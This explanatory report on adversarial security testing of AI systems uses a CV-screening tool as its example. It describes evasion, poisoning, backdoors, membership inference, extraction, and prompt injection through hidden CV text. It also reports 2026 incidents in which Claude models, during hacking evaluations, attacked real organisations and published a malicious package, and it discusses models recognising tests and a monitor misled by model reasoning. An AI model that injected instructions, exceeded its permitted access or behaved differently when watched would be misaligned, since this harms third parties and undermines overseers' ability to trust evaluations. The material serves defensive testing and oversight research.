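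The survey is weaker evidence than it first appears. Only 8% of those invited replied, and the researchers had looked for people who already worked in areas such as robustness or auditing. Respondents also had little reason to disagree with requirements such as checking audit data for errors. Because 41 of the 43 requirements were "strongly supported", the results don't help a small company decide which ones to tackle first. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tried the list in real audits.

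Neither proposal sets a limit such as 5%, and a single limit for all sectors would have the same problem as a single accuracy figure. But requiring every provider to publish all four parts of its claims would remove much of the vagueness. One provider might promise that at most 5% of decisions will change across twelve templates, and another that at most 2% will change across three. An employer whose applicants all fill in the same online form could reasonably choose the second, while one that accepts CVs by email would probably want the first.

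## Security testing of predictive models against deliberate attack

An applicant who wants an interview can search for the changes to a CV that raise its score the most, unlike a bad scanner, which garbles characters at random. Security tests simulate this search. The tests described here suit predictive models, which classify or score cases, as the screening tool does. Systems that follow written instructions are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which needs separate tests.

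### Who attacks, and with what

A claim that a tool resists 90% of attacks is useful only if the provider specifies which attacks. A threat model does this by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, sorts attackers' goals into three groups: stopping the system from serving other users, making it give wrong outputs, and extracting private information. An attacker may have full knowledge of the system (a "white-box" attack), partial knowledge, or only the ability to send inputs and see outputs ("black-box"). The attacker may also control some of the training data, the labels, the model, its source code or the inputs it receives in use.

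For the screening tool, the provider might list four attackers:

| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge | Access and budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant | A place on the shortlist | The job advert and online advice | Edits one CV and learns only whether an invitation comes |
| CV-writing service | Shortlist places for all its clients | Results of past clients | Poses as an employer and gets scores for 1,000 CVs |
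| Rival software company | A copy of the tool | The general design | Buys a licence and scores 50,000 applications |
| Dishonest data supplier | An advantage for CVs with a certain phrase | The format of the training data | Adds 100 fake records |

A tool could withstand the first attacker and still fail against the second. Applicants have no reason to lower their own scores, so a test of the first two attackers should start with unqualified people whom the tool rejects and count how many get onto the shortlist after the attack.

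Testers often attack a system with full knowledge of how it works, although hardly any applicant has that knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this shows how the system performs in the worst case. Attackers without full knowledge are also less limited than they seem. They can train a substitute model and craft inputs against it, and those inputs often fool the original too. Recent query-only attacks on image classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Still, a full-knowledge result can exaggerate the danger from an ordinary applicant, so it helps to report a query-only result beside it.

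### Evasion as a search

The tester treats evasion, changing an input so that a finished model gets it wrong, as an optimisation problem:

maximise L(x′, y) over all allowed versions x′ of the input x

The loss L grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer y. The threat model defines which altered versions of the input are allowed. For images, it usually limits either the change to each colour value or the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

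The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give a general formula, which for a limit on each separate value becomes

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α × sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

The gradient ∇L shows how the loss responds to a small change in each value. At each iteration, the method moves every value by a step α in the direction that raises the loss, and Proj pulls back any value that has gone past the limit.

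The toy scoring rule from the robustness tests, score = 2a − b + 0.5, shows the difference from random noise. Each input can again move by up to 0.55, and a score below zero means rejection. Lowering *a* and raising *b* both reduce the score, so with steps of 0.2 the search goes as follows:

| Step | a | b | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
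| 3 | 0.45 | 1.55 | −0.15 |

The third step would have reached 0.4 and 1.6, but Proj moved both values back to the limit. Three steps find the failure that 100 random trials usually miss. (An applicant would push the score up instead, but the arithmetic is the same.)

The gap between the worst-case change and a typical random change grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a score adds up 1,000 inputs of equal weight, and each can move by up to e. The score can change by as much as 1,000e, but random changes mostly cancel out and typically total around 18e. If the score starts 100e above the cut-off, a search for harmful changes can easily flip the decision, while random noise almost never will.

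The text of a CV can't be changed by a small numeric amount, so the tester lists allowed edits, such as replacing words with synonyms or reordering paragraphs, and searches for the combination that raises the score most. Recruiters then check that the edited CV still describes the same qualifications. Without that check, the test may count a real improvement to the application as a successful attack.

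### Robust accuracy and its pass mark

Robust accuracy is the share of test cases that the model still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within the stated limits:

robust accuracy = cases that no allowed change turns into an error / all cases

Testers can rarely try every allowed change to an input, so they count a case as robust if their attack failed on it. The measured share of robust cases is an upper bound on the true share, and a better attack can only lower it. Formal proofs give a lower bound on the true share.

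Suppose the screening tool rejects 340 of 400 unqualified applicants, a specificity of 85%. Testers then reword the CVs and get 100 of the 340 onto the shortlist. The tool now rejects 240 of the 400, so its specificity under attack is 60%. The attack success rate is 29% if the testers divide by the 340 applicants originally rejected and 25% if they divide by all 400, so they have to report which denominator they used. The 95% confidence interval around the 60% runs from 55% to 65%, but it reflects only chance in the choice of applicants and doesn't account for attacks that the testers didn't think of.

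Whether a specificity of 60% under attack is acceptable depends on how many people will use the attack. The provider's minimum specificity is 80%. If a share u of unqualified applicants rewords their CVs this way, specificity is 85% − 25% × u, which stays above 80% until u reaches a fifth. The share might be lower than that at release but could exceed it within a month of somebody starting to sell the method online. A cautious provider would therefore set the pass mark as if every unqualified applicant used the attack.

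### Planting poison in the training data

To test resistance to data poisoning, the provider attacks a copy of its own training process. Testers pick a trigger, such as an odd but harmless phrase, add fake applications that contain it and carry the label "qualified", and retrain. Then they score new unqualified applications with and without the phrase. The results might look like this for 20,000 training records:

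| Fake records | Unqualified applicants shortlisted, no phrase | The same applicants with the phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 20 | 15% | 19% |
| 100 | 15% | 62% |
| 200 | 15% | 94% |

The middle column shows why an ordinary accuracy test would miss the problem. The pass criterion could be that 100 fake records, the most that one supplier could plausibly add, raise the shortlisting rate by no more than two percentage points. This tool fails that criterion. The provider can then switch on a filter for suspicious records, count how many planted and genuine records it removes, and repeat the test. According to Vassilev and colleagues, such filters work best when the poison is a fairly large part of the data, so a test that plants only large amounts will overstate how well they work. Testers should also retrain several times without poison to measure how much the results vary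 by chance.

Attackers have different goals, so the tester has to choose measures to match. Wrong labels scattered through the training data lower the model's overall performance, which shows up in the usual measures. But if an attacker mislabels only graduates of one university, overall performance may barely change, so the tester has to compare the model's results for that group before and after the attack.

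Poisoning is fairly hard because most attackers have no access to a company's training data. The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe all involve systems that kept learning after release: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's spam filter and a malware-detection service. A screening tool that learns from each month's hires can be attacked in the same way, although applicants control only the text of their CVs, not the labels. Attackers who do not control the labels usually need to poison more records.

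### Checking a model that someone else trained

A provider that builds on a downloaded language model can't vary the poison in that model's training data, but it can scan the finished model. Some scans search for a short pattern that pushes almost any input towards the same output, and others use a second model trained to recognise models that have been tampered with.

The provider can test the scan by planting backdoors in some copies of the model but not others. Suppose the scan finds 18 of 20 backdoors triggered by a fixed phrase but only 3 of 20 triggered by a writing style, and raises one false alarm on 20 clean copies. A clean result for the downloaded model is then decent evidence that it has no fixed-phrase backdoor, but almost no evidence that it lacks one triggered by style. Real scans have a similar gap. Vassilev and colleagues note that most were designed for image classifiers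 and fixed patterns, and that some backdoors survive further training on clean data. They call protection against supply-chain poisoning an open problem. For now, records of where the file came from and checks that nobody has altered it since probably matter at least as much as the scan.

### Can an outsider tell who was in the training data?

In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. For a hiring tool, a correct guess could reveal that a person applied to a certain employer while working for another. Models tend to fit their training data more closely than new data, so the simplest attack classifies a record as training data whenever the model's loss on it is below a threshold.

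To test whether an attack can identify records used in training, the tester needs some records known to be in the training data (members) and some known not to be (non-members). The two groups must be alike, because if the members applied in 2024 and the non-members in 2026, the attack could tell them apart by date alone. Testers can avoid this by inventing 2,000 applicants, called canaries, and adding a random half of them to the training data. Suppose the attack then flags 60 of the 1,000 members and 10 of the 1,000 non-members. Its overall accuracy is 52.5%, barely better than guessing, yet 60 of the 70 applicants it flagged were in the training data. A pass mark for average accuracy would miss this, so the provider should limit the share of members found at a low false positive rate, for instance to 2% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

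The figure of 60 correct flags out of 70 also assumes that half the people the attacker checks were in the data. If only 1% were, about 6% of the flags would be correct.

Differential privacy, a method of training with added noise, puts a mathematical limit on this attack. In its strictest form it guarantees that

share of members flagged ≤ e^ε × share of non-members flagged

where ε is a setting that the provider chooses. At ε = 1 the ratio can't exceed 2.7. The canaries gave a ratio of 6, so if a larger test confirmed it, a provider claiming ε = 1 would have made a mistake somewhere. Testing is even more useful at high settings, where the guarantee is weak. The 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61, and in the strict form that would permit a ratio of over 300 million. Vassilev and colleagues recommend such audits alongside the theory, because worst-case analysis often gives a poor idea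 of how much a system really leaks.

### Copying the model through its answers

Model extraction means rebuilding a model from its outputs. The toy rule is easy to extract. An attacker who submits (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) gets scores of 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. The first score is the constant, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 2 and −1. A linear rule with 50 inputs would take 51 queries. Large neural networks are far harder to reconstruct. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that even finding a functionally equivalent model is computationally prohibitive in general, but an approximate copy may be enough for an attacker.

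To test whether an attacker could copy a model by querying it, testers send the number of queries that a customer's licence allows, train a copy on the answers and measure how often it agrees with the original on new applications. They also need a baseline, such as a model trained on public data without any queries. If the copy agrees with the original on 93% of applications and the baseline agrees on 88%, the queries added only five percentage points. The pass criterion could limit that gain. It could also limit how many of the CVs that fool the copy also fool the real tool, since attackers often steal a model to prepare another attack.

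An attacker learns less about the model if the system returns only "shortlisted" or "not shortlisted" instead of a score, or if it limits the number of queries. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers can get around such measures. Differential privacy doesn't help here because it protects the training data, not the model.

### How weak attacks made bad defences look good

An attack may fail because the model is strong or because the attack is weak. Researchers have repeatedly concluded that a model was strong when the attack was weak.

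Suppose the provider tries to protect the toy rule by rounding *a* and *b* to whole numbers before computing the score. This makes the rule more fragile. Any *a* below 0.5 now counts as 0, and about one in 23 random changes flips the decision, compared with one in 215 before. PGD misses this because a small change to either input usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero, the search never leaves its starting point, and the test finds no successful attack. If the tester instead computes the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, the search again ends at 0.45 and 1.55, where the rounded score is −1.5.

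Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found the same problem in published research. They examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients being missing, random or numerically unusable. The researchers adapted attacks to each of these defences and broke six completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. One of the two remaining defences still scored 47%. It used a version of adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers for the altered inputs.

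They also listed signs that an attack is too weak:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- An attack that only sends queries beats one with full knowledge.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient search misses, as it would with the rounded toy rule.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't increase the attack's success.
- Even unlimited changes don't bring success on every case.

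By 2020, nearly all researchers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. Most added no robustness. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it enough to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but selection alone can't easily explain why all 13 failed. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and always need tuning by hand.

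That conclusion may not last. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break image-classifier defences on their own. One agent broke 75% of 24 defences written as teaching exercises, but only 13% of 51 taken from real research code. Another broke 54% and 21% respectively. These agents used models from early 2025 or before. Current models are much better at long programming tasks and would probably break far more of the defences, so a provider shouldn't count on a shortage of experts to keep attackers away.

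### Current results and test practice

RobustBench, the most widely used public benchmark, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the accuracy of RobustBench's 186 adversarially trained models on unaltered images with that of ordinary models of the same or similar design.

| Test images and allowed change | Models | Mean accuracy, unaltered images | Mean robust accuracy | Mean accuracy lost to the defence |
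| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, each colour value by 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, each colour value by 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, each colour value by 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust model in the first row correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of attacked ones. The best defended model therefore fails on a quarter of the images when each colour value changes by about 3%, even though the task is simple and researchers have worked on it for years. About half of the comparisons in the last column use an ordinary model of similar rather than identical design. With exact matches alone, the average loss ranges from 4 to 14 points.

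These losses matter to a provider whose system must meet several minimum scores. If the screening tool lost 7.6 points of sensitivity, it would fall from 90% to about 82% and miss its 85% minimum. A loss measured on photographs can't be assumed to apply to CVs, but the provider needs to rerun its accuracy tests after adding a defence.

The choice of attack can greatly change the result. The 2026 paper *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* includes a CIFAR-10 model that scores 86% on unaltered images, 60% under the weakest attack and 48% under AutoAttack. A provider that ran only the weakest attack could have advertised the 60% score.

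AutoAttack is a sensible minimum, but it is the same for every model, so it can't replace an attack designed for a particular defence. Some newer test software is designed to catch some of the old mistakes automatically. The tool in *Auto-ART* (2026) first checks for unusable gradients, partly by comparing attacks that use full knowledge of the model with attacks that can only query it. It then tests the model under three distance measures instead of one. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) explains why using several measures matters: adversarial training against one kind of change doesn't protect against others. The same paper concludes that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

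### Are tiny changes realistic?

A common objection to these benchmarks is that real attackers don't adjust pixels by 3%, and the evidence largely supports it. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing websites had marked as uncertain. The attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images. The identity-checking service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people in the second half of 2020. According to US prosecutors, one man used wigs to get fake driving licences past it as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

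The phishing sample, however, contains only cases that the detector was unsure about, so it excludes any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. Researchers have also shown that optimised attacks can work outside image files. Some misled face recognition with printed spectacle frames, or a road sign classifier with black and white stickers. Others evaded a commercial email filter by training a substitute model and using what they learned from it. As far as is known, these attacks remained research demonstrations.

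Security tests should include optimised attacks even where real attackers use crude ones, but the search should be limited to changes that an attacker could really make. In network security, attack methods developed for images often produce traffic that couldn't exist, because they ignore the constraints on real network data. Similarly, an optimised attack on a CV-screening tool could produce a string of nonsense words that scores well but that any recruiter would reject. The tool's provider would learn more from testing CVs that contain phrases copied from the job advert, long lists of skills or text that only the software can see. Pixel benchmarks are useful for comparing defences, since everyone uses the same limits, but they provide little evidence of whether a particular product is secure.

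### What ETSI's guide covers

*Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from the European telecoms standards body ETSI, compares 20 ways of generating attacks, 12 for testers with full knowledge of the model and eight for testers with none. It rates them by the computation required, the number of queries and the quality of the altered inputs. Projected gradient descent (PGD), for example, needs few queries but a lot of computation and careful tuning. Most of the methods were developed for images.

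The guide also covers when to stop testing. ETSI prefers a measure of robustness with a goal that the provider sets beforehand. It warns against relying on coverage measures alone, such as the share of a neural network's units that the tests activate, because they aren't enough to make a network more robust. That share is the nearest equivalent to code coverage in ordinary software, where testers often stop once their tests have run most of the code.

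It also warns that a system must not recognise the test inputs and behave differently for them. Public attack examples in the training data can cause the same problem by accident, so every test should include some new attack examples.

ETSI's guide covers single machine-learning components but not how they work together. This is a large gap for the screening tool. An applicant who hides white text on a white background exploits a weakness in the software that extracts the text, while the model correctly processes the words it receives.

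### The testing clause of prEN 18282

The European standard that will deal directly with Article 15(5) is still a draft and has no legal effect yet. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), or prEN 18282, went out for comment in May. Clause 11 sets requirements for verification and testing. The example for the screening tool in the right-hand column below is not part of the draft.

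| Heading in clause 11 | Possible test of the screening tool |
| --- | --- |
| 11.1 General requirements | |
| 11.2 Life cycle triggers | Repeat the attacks when the language model or training data change |
| 11.3 Types of cybersecurity testing | |
| 11.4 Poisoning resistance testing | Plant fake applications and retrain |
| 11.5 Adversarial testing | Search for rewordings that get unqualified applicants shortlisted |
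| 11.6 Confidentiality testing | Try to identify canaries and to copy the model |
| 11.7 Model or algorithm exploitation testing | Look for design flaws that an attacker could use |
| 11.8 Composite and red-team testing | Let outsiders combine attacks freely |
| 11.9 Acceptance criteria | Fix the pass marks |

The clause on adversarial testing covers general requirements, identifying relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. The last of these is welcome because it makes threat models part of the test. The clause is less than four pages long, so it can hardly contain detailed procedures for every kind of model.

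The definitions also affect what providers will test. CEN-CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which fits altered pixels but not a wig or a page of hidden text. Their definition of model evasion has no such limit and covers any attack that alters correct behaviour on certain inputs. A provider that looked only at the first definition could leave out the attacks people use in practice. Data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while in use, so tests of a tool that looks up job descriptions in a shared database would need to cover that database too.

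According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure achieves its goal. But the introduction allows providers to use an alternative when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, if they justify it in the technical documentation. Following the draft also does not guarantee protection against all attacks. This flexibility is reasonable, given how often defences have failed, but it again leaves much of the judgement to the provider.

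Composite tests can reveal a danger that separate tests miss. Suppose the CV-writing service builds a copy of the tool and rewords its clients' CVs until 70% of the unqualified ones pass the copy. If 40% of those also pass the real tool, the service gets 28% of its unqualified clients onto the shortlist without seeing the model. A provider that had tested only extraction might have dismissed the copy as a purely commercial loss.

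An acceptance criterion for any of these attacks should also state how hard the testers tried. For example, a criterion that at least 80% of unqualified applicants are still rejected is easy to meet if an engineer runs one standard attack for an afternoon. Meeting it is much stronger evidence if two specialists who didn't build the defence spent three weeks attacking the model with full access to it, and the provider recorded everything they tried.

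## Adversarial testing of systems built on language models

To fool a classifier, an attacker has to search for an input that it misclassifies. If a CV-screening tool contains a general-purpose language model, an applicant can try the simpler approach of putting instructions to the model in the CV. For example, the applicant might add a line of white text at the bottom asking for a top score. A recruiter who opens the file won't see the line, but the text-extraction software will pass it to the model with the rest of the text.

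### What a language model changes

A language model receives the company's instructions and the applicant's CV as one stretch of text, and nothing reliably marks which words are instructions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested this weakness. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes it as the latest form of an old security problem, the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions where the model expects data. The injection is indirect if the attacker plants them in a document, email or web page that the model reads later, as the applicant does with the CV.

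Inputs and outputs are also open-ended. An applicant can write anything, in any language, and the model may return a paragraph of reasons as well as a score. So testers can't list every allowed input, and they need a way to grade free text.

Access to tools makes a successful attack more harmful. Suppose the company adds an assistant that can read the employer's applicant files and send emails. Developers call a system that acts through such tools an agent. An attacker who controls the scoring model can get the wrong person onto a shortlist, while one who controls the assistant might get it to email other applicants' data to a stranger.

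Finally, another company usually supplies the model. The provider of the screening tool often can't inspect the model's internals, so it can't run attacks that need full knowledge of them. The supplier may also replace the model after the provider has finished testing.

### Hidden text in real applications

Some job applicants already hide prompt injections in their CVs. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ and found them in about 1%. The share peaked in 2024 and has since fallen slightly, but the number of CVs with injections keeps growing because people send more applications. The 1% figure excludes visible flattery and any injections the detectors missed.

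More than 90% of the injected passages contained no instructions, only material such as lists of skills or invented experience that software would read but recruiters wouldn't. At most about one CV in a thousand tried to instruct the model. A tester who tries only instructions would therefore miss the most common attack.

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such text works by having two models rank ten invented CVs for an IT support job, with and without one added sentence in one CV. When all ten candidates had five years' experience, a sentence ordering the model to prefer the candidate raised the CV by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini. A CV that starts in an average position can rise only 4.5 places, so DeepSeek-V3.2 must have put it at or near the top almost every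 time. A sentence that praised the candidate worked just as well on DeepSeek-V3.2 but raised the CV by only 0.6 places with GPT-4o-mini.

In another test, half the candidates had ten years' experience and half had five. With DeepSeek's model, an instruction inserted in a less experienced candidate's CV raised that CV by 6.5 places on average. Only four other candidates had as little experience, so on average the CV must have overtaken at least two or three candidates with twice as much. Baxi and colleagues say this happens occasionally, which seems to understate the result.

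The advantage disappeared once about 80% of the CVs contained the added sentence, because they can't all rank first. That limit wouldn't protect the screening tool, which scores each application separately against a fixed cut-off. If hidden text adds 15 points to one applicant's score, it can add 15 to everyone's. The exact effects probably don't carry over to current products, because the experiment used two older models, one job and two short sentences.

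### A red-team exercise, step by step

Red teaming is open-ended adversarial testing, in which people or automated attackers look for failures that nobody has listed in advance. The provider still needs to plan it, starting with the scope, which covers the exact version of the model, its instructions, the text extraction, the cut-off and the tools. It also includes a threat model and a list of what the attackers must leave alone, such as real applicants' data.

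Next comes a list of harms, each with a way to detect it and a pass mark. For the screening tool and its new assistant, it might begin like this:

| Harm | How the grader detects it | Severity | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An unqualified applicant gets onto the shortlist | The score passes the cut-off with the hidden text but not without it | Moderate | At most 3% of attempts |
| The summary for recruiters contains an invented qualification | A second language model compares the summary with the visible CV | Moderate | At most 3% of attempts |
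| Another applicant's score falls | The rest of the batch gets different scores when the altered CV is in it | High | At most 0.5% of attempts |
| The assistant emails personal data to a stranger | A message arrives in a test mailbox | Critical | No success in 3,000 varied attempts |

Success rates should be reported separately for each harm, because an average doesn't show how serious the successful attacks were. CAISI tested five harmful tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely between tasks. Data theft succeeded less often than most tasks, yet it would do far more damage than the harmless email.

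A provider can combine human attackers, who are good at inventing new approaches, with software that can try thousands of variations. Specialists find a promising approach, and a language model repeatedly rewrites it and checks the score. The attackers' skill matters, since a few skilled participants appear to have had an outsized influence on the results of the public competition run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) and described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

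A person or a program then has to grade the attempts. Dziemian and colleagues used two graders for most scenarios. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack from the user. Replies had to score above 7 to count as a success for the attacker. They chose that threshold from experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data. A different threshold could have changed the success rates.

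A grader's errors matter most when successes are rare. Suppose attackers make 2,000 attempts to get an invented qualification into the summary, and 40 of them, or 2%, really work. The grading model catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the failures. It flags 36 real successes and 39 failures, for an apparent success rate of 3.8%, and the provider would think that the tool had missed its 3% limit. If the provider knows the error rates, it can correct the figure:

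true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the grader flags 3.8% of attempts as successful, with a false alarm rate of 2% and a detection rate of 90%, the estimated true success rate is (3.8 − 2) / (90 − 2), or about 2%. People can estimate the false alarm rate by grading a sample of the attempts themselves. The detection rate is harder to estimate this way because only four of the 1,925 unflagged attempts succeeded, and a random sample of 200 would probably contain none of them. It is easier to mix 100 known successes into the attempts the grader checks and count how many it flags.

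### Fixing the tool and testing it again

*ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark for screening tools, attributes the vulnerability to applicants' text reaching the channel that carries instructions. White text and tiny type are only ways of delivering that text, so a filter for hidden text would not stop an instruction in plain view, for instance halfway through a long cover letter. Separating instructions from data addresses that attack, but the model would still read a hidden list of skills as part of the CV, because the list contains no instructions.

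The provider probably needs both fixes. Zhang and colleagues describe two detectors for hidden text. One gives a vision-language model an image of each page and the extracted text, and looks for words that appear only in the extracted text. The other looks for features such as very small type or text close to the background colour, then asks a language model whether the passage looks deliberate. General-purpose injection detectors did poorly on the same task because a short injected passage makes up so little of a long CV.

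Testers should also run any filter on honest applications. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications contain hidden text, and the filter catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of the others, perhaps because a template left white text behind. It flags 194 applications, 99 of them from people who did nothing wrong. The tool should therefore send flagged applications to a recruiter rather than reject them.

After the fix, the testers repeat the old attacks to see whether they still work, then look for new ones. The second step matters more, because testing only with old attacks can make a fix look more effective than it is. CAISI found that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, with the strongest succeeding 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop attacks specifically for the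 new version. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had kept back for the final test.

### Why attempts have to be counted

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. A hiring tool could realistically face 100 attempts even if nobody tries twice, for example if 10,000 people apply and 1% of them hide text in their CVs.

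How much one successful attack matters depends on the harm it does. An extra unqualified person on a shortlist of 3,000 wastes a few minutes of a recruiter's time, whereas an email full of personal data is a serious breach. If 3,000 attempts all fail, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about one in 1,000 on the success rate. At that rate, an attacker who tries 100 times still has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. Removing the assistant's ability to email new addresses would be safer than continuing to test whether somebody can misuse it.

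Real attempts are rarely independent. CAISI repeated its attacks for the five harmful tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached practically 100%. Some attacks must have failed nearly every time.

The number of different attacks therefore matters as much as the number of attempts. If 1% of attack texts always work and the rest never do, repeating one text 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while trying 100 different texts has a 63% chance. A provider could report "100 attempts" in either case, so its records should show how many different attacks it tried and how often it repeated each one.

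### What the large exercises found

Public competitions supply more attempted attacks than most companies could afford. Gray Swan ran one for the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. The company reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts to trigger 44 harmful behaviours in 22 models, and that about 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025).

A more recent competition, run by Dziemian and colleagues, tested only indirect prompt injection. In it, 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

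If attempts were independent, an attacker would need eight tries for an even chance of success against the weakest of these models and 139 against the strongest. The difference is useful, but 139 tries is not many for an automated attacker. In the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked.

As with attacks on classifiers, the overall success rate depends on the denominator. Participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for grading after seeing how the agent had responded. They succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

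Attackers in the competition had more help than usual because they saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single turn. The bound doesn't cover attackers who adapt over several turns, or cases where a provider's instructions make the model easier to mislead.

A more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant to attack, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and the easiest to attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) reports that attacks developed against resistant models tended to work on less resistant ones too, but not the other way round. If the screening company switches to a cheaper model, existing attacks may start to work on its tool.

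These rates are already dated because the leading developers have since replaced the models, so the organisers want to repeat the competition every quarter. By late 2026, some of the most worrying results came from tests in which agents broke into real companies' systems while trying to complete their assigned tasks, even though nobody had planted an instruction.

### When a model recognises the test

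A test predicts a model's behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way during the test. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual because its behaviour is likely to be checked, or worse because nothing real is at stake.

In one case from 2026, the second explanation looked convincing at first. During several hacking exercises, Anthropic's models attacked real organisations over an internet connection that had been left open by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the attacks mainly to faulty test arrangements. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and the models often repeated this in their written reasoning.

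Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) withdrew much of that explanation. Researchers had rerun the model Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its attack, changing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model mention possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies given the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards whatever let it continue, and regrets using what the model wrote to make strong claims about what it believed.

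Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after writing that their environment was simulated. This was correct, so the result doesn't show what they would do in a real system, and Anthropic is cautious about it for that reason.

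Monitors can make the same mistake. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads models' reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A grader that reads an agent's explanations as well as its actions may be misled in the same way. Checking the test mailbox is a safer way to detect the email harm.

The provider of the screening tool can check whether the model detects tests by running each attack on both obviously artificial applications, with names like "Test Applicant 7", and realistic ones mixed into an ordinary batch. If hidden text works on 1% of the artificial applications and 4% of the realistic ones, 4% is the better estimate of the attack's success rate in real use. Equal rates would be some evidence that the model isn't detecting tests, but not proof, because it may detect both kinds.

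### When a test reaches real systems

Realistic tests can harm organisations outside the test. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real computer systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In another exercise, the invented target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. It got into a database of the company's real data, and in July Anthropic rated this the most serious impact it had found. By then, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

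Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 test runs and reported three incidents. That search missed some runs with internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, which was possible only because it had kept them, and found no other case as severe.

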